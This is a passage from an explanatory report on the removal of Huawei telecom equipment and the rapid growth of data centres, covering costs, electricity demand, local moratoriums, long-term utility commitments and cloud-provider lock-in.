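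Operators removed Huawei equipment fastest from the network core, which has few sites. In October 2022 the government issued legal orders to enforce its policy and moved the deadline for the core from January to December 2023, citing the pandemic and supply problems. BT narrowly missed the new deadline, with a little of its traffic still passing through Huawei equipment. Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment from masts. Most of the replacements come from Nokia and Ericsson, which leaves operators more dependent on two Nordic companies.

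### The American bill

The American programme was harder on the companies doing the work, many of them small rural operators that had chosen Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE because of the price. Congress ordered the removal in March 2020 and promised to reimburse the operators. That September the FCC published their own estimate of about $1.8 billion, and in December Congress set aside $1.9 billion. By June 2022 the commission had reviewed the claims and put the cost at $4.98 billion. Part of the increase came from Congress letting larger companies apply, and much of the rest came from earlier estimates that had been too low.

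The commission could then repay only about 40 cents of each approved dollar. Most operators had to find the rest, wait, or stop halfway with two sets of equipment to maintain. Tower crews were scarce and deliveries were late. Only a handful of the 126 approved projects had finished by early 2024, and the commission granted repeated extensions. Its chair warned Congress that some companies might withdraw or shut down parts of their networks, including in places where they were the only provider. In December 2024, after the shortfall had held up the work for more than two years, Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid by selling rights to radio frequencies.

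### The European Union's rules

EU governments agreed on a common set of measures in January 2020, but each could decide whether to use them. By mid-2023 only ten of the 27 had restricted or excluded suppliers they considered risky. In 2024 Germany settled for an agreement that its operators would remove Huawei and ZTE from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management software elsewhere in the network by the end of 2029.

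Estimates of the cost of full removal vary widely. In 2019 the operators' trade body, GSMA, put the cost of banning Chinese suppliers from Europe's 5G networks at €55 billion, including higher prices from weaker competition. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy critical of Huawei, put the cost of replacing the equipment at about $3.5 billion, excluding equipment old enough to need replacing anyway. The smaller figure is closer to the cost of an orderly removal over several years, but it omits the cost of losing a low-cost competitor.

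In January 2026 the European Commission made two proposals, within two days, to speed up both kinds of removal. One would give mobile operators three years to remove key equipment supplied by companies on an official high-risk list. The other aims to close copper networks across the Union by 2035. Neither is binding until the European Parliament and the member governments approve it.

### Who lost the service

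Retiring copper lines and removing Huawei equipment are both forms of replacement. Most British landline customers keep their number and handset, and mobile customers seldom know which company made the equipment on the mast. But thousands of Virgin Media's telecare customers temporarily lost the service they needed most. Many other customers have lost the power supplied through the copper wire and now have a battery that lasts some hours. For customers who refuse to switch, or who live where no alternative is available, replacement becomes shrinkage. So far the Huawei removals have mainly delayed improvements, although the warnings from rural America show how a badly funded replacement could also have ended in shrinkage.

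The bans would be much easier to undo than the closures. A government could lift a ban on Huawei, and operators could buy from it again when their current equipment wore out, since the masts, sites and customers would still be there. Reopening an analogue exchange would require parts that nobody makes and staff who remember how it works. BT has also begun selling its copper, and in 2024 it reported receiving £105 million from a recycling company for surplus cable.

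## Data centres: a system still expanding

While telephone companies empty their exchanges, technology companies are filling new data centres, which house servers (computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere) and their cooling and power equipment. Lopez and Girard's group mainly have data centres in mind when they argue that nobody can undo expansion. The railways and coal stations were already built, but much of the data centre system that planners expect by 2030 does not exist yet, so a government can limit it without dismantling anything.

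### How fast the system is growing

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). Use in data centres built for AI grew by 50 percent. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports world electricity consumption of 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total. They also accounted for roughly a twelfth of the growth in world consumption that year.

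The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world total. This implies growth of 14 percent a year, a little slower than in 2025 because shortages of chips, turbines, transformers and grid connections are slowing construction. The share varies widely from place to place. In Ireland, data centres used 5 percent of metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024.

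Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more, about $700 billion, in 2026. That is more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. The companies now have to raise some of this money from lenders and investors. Unlike the American companies that Unruh studied, which mostly invested their own earnings, these companies depend on investors' confidence, which can disappear quickly.

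Queues for grid connections contain more projects than companies will build. By May 2026, data centres in New York State had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), while the whole state's demand had peaked at about 32 gigawatts in the summer of 2025. But developers often apply in several places for a single project. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) recounts how AEP Ohio, an electricity company, stopped accepting large new requests in 2023 and lifted the pause in 2025 on new terms. New data centres had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, whether they used it or not, for up to 12 years. Once applicants had to commit money, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

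### Commitments that last for decades

A data centre can open within two or three years, but the equipment that supplies its power lasts much longer. In Saline Township, Michigan, the utility DTE won approval for a special contract to supply a project needing 1,383 megawatts, 1.7 times the capacity of the Palisades reactor. Technology companies have also signed 20- and 25-year contracts to restart closed American reactors. Other developers are building gas plants on their own sites because grid connections are slow. The IEA estimates that such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, and that to be reliable they need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's demand.

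If a customer leaves, someone still has to pay for the power station built to supply it. Michigan regulators approved terms that require customers above 100 megawatts to sign 15-year contracts, pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, and pay a fee if they leave early. As an invented example that leaves out the exit fee, suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at 5 percent to build a gas plant for one data centre and repays the loan over 30 years at $65 million a year.

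| What happens | Debt remaining | Still covered by the contract | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre leaves after 5 years, no contract | $917 million | $0 | $917 million |
| Leaves after 5 years, 15-year contract with an 80% minimum | $917 million | $402 million | $515 million |
| Leaves when the 15-year contract ends | $675 million | $0 | $675 million |

The last row shows the least obvious risk. A company that honours its contract in full can still leave two thirds of the debt unpaid, because the plant's repayments run twice as long as the contract. The utility could avoid this by having the data centre repay the plant's full cost in 15 years, which would raise the yearly payment to $96 million. PacifiCorp's customers paid off the Klamath dams early in much the same way. The loss would also be smaller if other customers needed the power, as they probably would in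 a growing city.

Transmission lines raise the same problem. Data centre operators often ask for larger connections than they need at first, so the utility has to decide how much to build before it knows how many servers the operators will install.

States have made long commitments through their tax laws too. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, exempts their equipment from sales tax until 2035, and in 2023 lawmakers let the largest investors keep the exemption until 2040 or 2050. Local governments collect property taxes on the same equipment. The state legislature's audit commission found that data centres provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in places where the industry was established. A county that pays its teachers with this money has a reason to want worn-out servers replaced. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026)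 reviews more than 700 policies and finds that governments have moved from offering incentives to imposing restrictions, but new restrictions do not necessarily cancel exemptions already granted.

Data centres have also reserved much of the world's output of memory chips. The IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 3 December 2026). In the same forecast, IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026, and the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. People who rely on the cheapest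 phones for the daily tasks that Girard and colleagues describe now compete with data centres for parts. The commitment of memory chips to data centres is probably shorter than the other commitments, because manufacturers can build more memory factories within a few years.

### Whether efficiency feeds the growth

Computing seems to be a very strong example of the rebound effect. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres use more electricity every year. The table combines the agency's figures with some arithmetic.

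| Change over about a year | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Energy for one identical task | 0.1 |
| Active users of the main AI providers | 3 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 1.5 |
| Identical tasks that this electricity could run | 15 |
| Identical tasks per user | 5 |

If falling energy use per task were the only cause of the growth, the formula from the sports club example would give an elasticity of about 1.18, which is high enough for efficiency gains to raise total consumption.

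Electricity is a small part of what AI costs. In August 2025 the head of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, said that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Spread over five years, Nvidia's share comes to about $7 billion a year. At full power, the centre would use 8.8 TWh of electricity a year, which would cost about $0.7 billion at $80 a megawatt-hour. Saving electricity alone therefore does little to make AI cheaper. Letting chips finish tasks sooner does more, because it saves both chip time and electricity.

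The figures also cannot separate tasks that became cheaper from new ones. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use. Generating video, or having an AI system work through a long job by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a text reply. Companies might have launched these services because computing became cheap, which is a rebound, or because the models had become good enough to be worth paying for. Some of the electricity is used to train new models, and some data centres were built because investors expected demand that had not yet arrived.

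Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that the amount of computing in data centres rose by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 percent because efficiency nearly kept up with demand. Rapid growth in total electricity use is therefore not inherent in the technology, but the next efficiency gain will not necessarily reduce it.

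Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list rebound effects and path dependence among the dangers of AI. They note that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite its efficiency gains. Their report reviews other research and does not measure a rebound. Measuring one would require comparing similar users who faced different prices for the same services, and companies publish too little about their energy use to make this easy.

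### Attempts to limit the growth

Several governments have tried to stop or slow new building, with different results.

| Place | What the authorities stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | New data centres, from 2019 | They resumed approvals in 2022 and ration capacity |
| Amsterdam area | New data centres, from July 2019 | They resumed approvals in 2020, with zones and power limits |
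| Netherlands | Very large data centres, from February 2022 | A permanent ban since 2024, except in two areas |
| Dublin | Most new grid connections, from late 2021 | New conditions replaced the restriction in December 2025 |
| New York State | Permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more, from July 2026 | The pause lasts until an environmental review ends |

Singapore stopped approving new data centres because they used about 7 percent of its electricity and the island has little land or renewable power. It lifted the pause because it wanted to remain a hub for digital business. In 2023 it chose four operators to build about 80 megawatts in total, a small addition to its existing 1,400, and the following year it offered at least 300 megawatts more for efficient designs. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The pause controlled growth in Singapore but moved some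 of it to a country with a more carbon-intensive grid.

**Ireland's** restriction on new data centre connections left much of the sector's growth untouched. The regulator told grid companies to judge applications partly by whether the local network had enough capacity, and the grid operator then said it was unlikely to connect new data centres around Dublin before 2028. Yet data centres' share of Irish electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because companies that already had connections kept adding servers. Some others asked to connect to the gas network and generate their own power. Under the rules of December 2025, new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must in time cover 80 percent of it with additional Irish renewable power. Ireland reopened connections to new data centres because it wanted the investment. The new rules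 should protect the grid, but they may also lead to more gas plants that will outlast the servers.

The Dutch limit has lasted longest. The national government imposed it after Meta planned an enormous data centre at Zeewolde, which the company later abandoned amid political opposition. Ministers thought such centres used too much land and renewable power for the benefit they brought the country. The ban covers sites larger than ten hectares that need at least 70 megawatts. Its two exceptions include the places where Google and Microsoft had already built, so it stops such centres from spreading elsewhere but does not remove existing ones. Amsterdam ended its own pause in 2020, with conditions, but by the end of 2023 the city was again refusing most new sites.

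In the United States, most restrictions are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Nobody has an exact total. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 local pauses in July, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities found 76 places that had at least attempted a pause or a ban, most of them successfully, and three that had adopted permanent bans, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Bommarito's total of 222 is larger because it includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. Of the 222, the online dataset for *Moratorium Nation* lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

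Most pauses are meant to be temporary, with a median length of one year in Bommarito's inventory, and councils use the time to write planning rules. Coweta County, Georgia, which faced a proposed $17 billion campus, replaced its 180-day pause with a permanent ordinance on schedule. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a $1 billion campus backed by Meta withdrew its request. Marshall County, Indiana, began with a two-year pause in 2025 and now has a permanent ban. Many pauses look legally weak, since 59 percent of the 348 texts Bommarito examined do not define what they prohibit.

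A local pause can also send the developer to the next county, which then adopts a pause of its own. Bommarito describes parts of Michigan and Georgia where neighbouring pauses have temporarily closed off a whole region. States can override local choices. In 2025 West Virginia barred its municipalities from banning or pausing data centres, and Virginia's courts have held that its counties have no power to freeze development applications.

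New York is the first state to adopt a pause on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state environmental department from deciding on new permits while officials study the effects on power, water, air and noise. Her office says the pause will last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit. It does not cover local permits or applications that were already complete. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, but Hochul's office thought it needed more work, according to the Associated Press (2026). The agency also reports that New York has not attracted the largest data centres. New York therefore lost less by pausing than Virginia would. Maine's legislators passed a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's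 Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national pause in March, which Congress has not adopted.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data and involve residents. The record so far supports that. The pauses in Singapore, Ireland and Ohio ended with stricter terms, and none of the places in the table closed a working data centre.

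### Dependence on the services

Closing a data centre and leaving a cloud provider are different problems. A company that rents computing from Microsoft depends on Microsoft's software and may not know or care whether the servers are in Dublin or Stockholm. It would still depend on that software if every data centre near Dublin closed and the work moved elsewhere.

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power over the internet. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market and that fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. At that rate, about 90 percent would still be with the same provider after ten years. The authority found obstacles to switching, including fees for moving data out and software that works with only one provider, though the low rate could also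 reflect customer satisfaction.

Rewriting software is probably a larger obstacle to changing cloud providers than the data transfer fee. A hypothetical retailer that pays $2 million a year for cloud services could save 10 percent with a rival. Moving its 500 terabytes of data at five cents a gigabyte would cost $25,000, but rewriting its programs would take six engineers one year and cost $900,000. The savings would cover these costs after 4.6 years, or after 4.5 years without the transfer fee.

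The European Union's Data Act addresses both obstacles. Since September 2025 providers have had to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days. They can take up to seven months where a faster move is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching. Providers must also open their interfaces and let customers export their data in usable formats. But the retailer still has to pay its own engineers, so the law's effect will depend more on how well the services work together than on the ban on fees.

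American officials worry about a newer dependence. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies are adopting Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, the trained numbers that allow anyone to run a model on their own computers. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs say the models are a security risk and would take years to remove later. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure now, and developing American alternatives.

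The comparison with Huawei's equipment supports them only in part. Operators had to send crews to thousands of masts, but a company can replace a model by changing software. If a program only sends text to a model and receives a reply, its owner may be able to switch to another model within days. Removal takes longer if the company has trained the model on its own data, or if suppliers have built it into products without telling customers, leaving it as undocumented as some of Britain's old telephone lines. An estimate of "years" is plausible for a government with thousands of contractors, but less so for a single software company. The chairs also want restrictions, so they have a reason to stress how hard a later removal would be. Still, they are proposing to act while changing course is easy, which Collingridge thought governments rarely manage.

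### Which parts are likely to last

Data centres are arguably less locked in than their size suggests. Their servers, the most expensive part, wear out or become outdated within years, whereas the Klamath dams stood for decades. If investors lost confidence, companies could stop replacing servers, and most of the computing capacity would disappear within a decade without any demolition.

| Part | Typical life | If demand for computing falls |
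|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5–6 years | The owner stops replacing them |
| Cooling and backup power | 15–20 years | Some of it can serve another building |
| Building | 30 years or more | Another firm may use it for storage or industry |
| Gas power station | 30–40 years | It sells to other customers, or they pay its debts |
| Transmission line | 40 years or more | It serves other users if there are any nearby |

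A closed data centre's grid connection could serve a factory or a battery, just as gas and wind projects could take over the connections left by Britain's old coal stations. A connection in a remote place with no other industry would be worth much less.

The benefits of data centres are another reason not to dismantle them. Steady demand spreads the fixed costs of a grid over more sales, as Insull discovered, and the IEA says that data centres need not raise electricity prices where there is spare capacity. AI centres are less steady customers, since their servers' demand can swing by more than half of its rated level within a second, and operators need batteries to smooth it. The IEA also estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, almost four times the 3.4 exajoules that data centres are expected to use in 2030. But the saving depends on industries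 adopting these uses widely, and the IEA found that energy companies lack the skills to do so.

The long-lived commitments are mostly outside the data centre, in power stations, transmission lines, tax laws and the budgets of counties that rely on the revenue. People outside the industry can end up paying for them. Owners could leave a site when its chips need replacing every few years, but they usually have reason to stay. On Nvidia's figures, refilling an existing one-gigawatt site costs roughly $35 billion and building a new one costs at least $50 billion, so a company that still wants the capacity will refill the old site. Local governments seldom have a say in that decision, because a grid connection usually has no expiry date. They would have a say if connection agreements lasted 15 years and needed public approval to continue, as they did when the Klamath dams needed a new federal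 licence.
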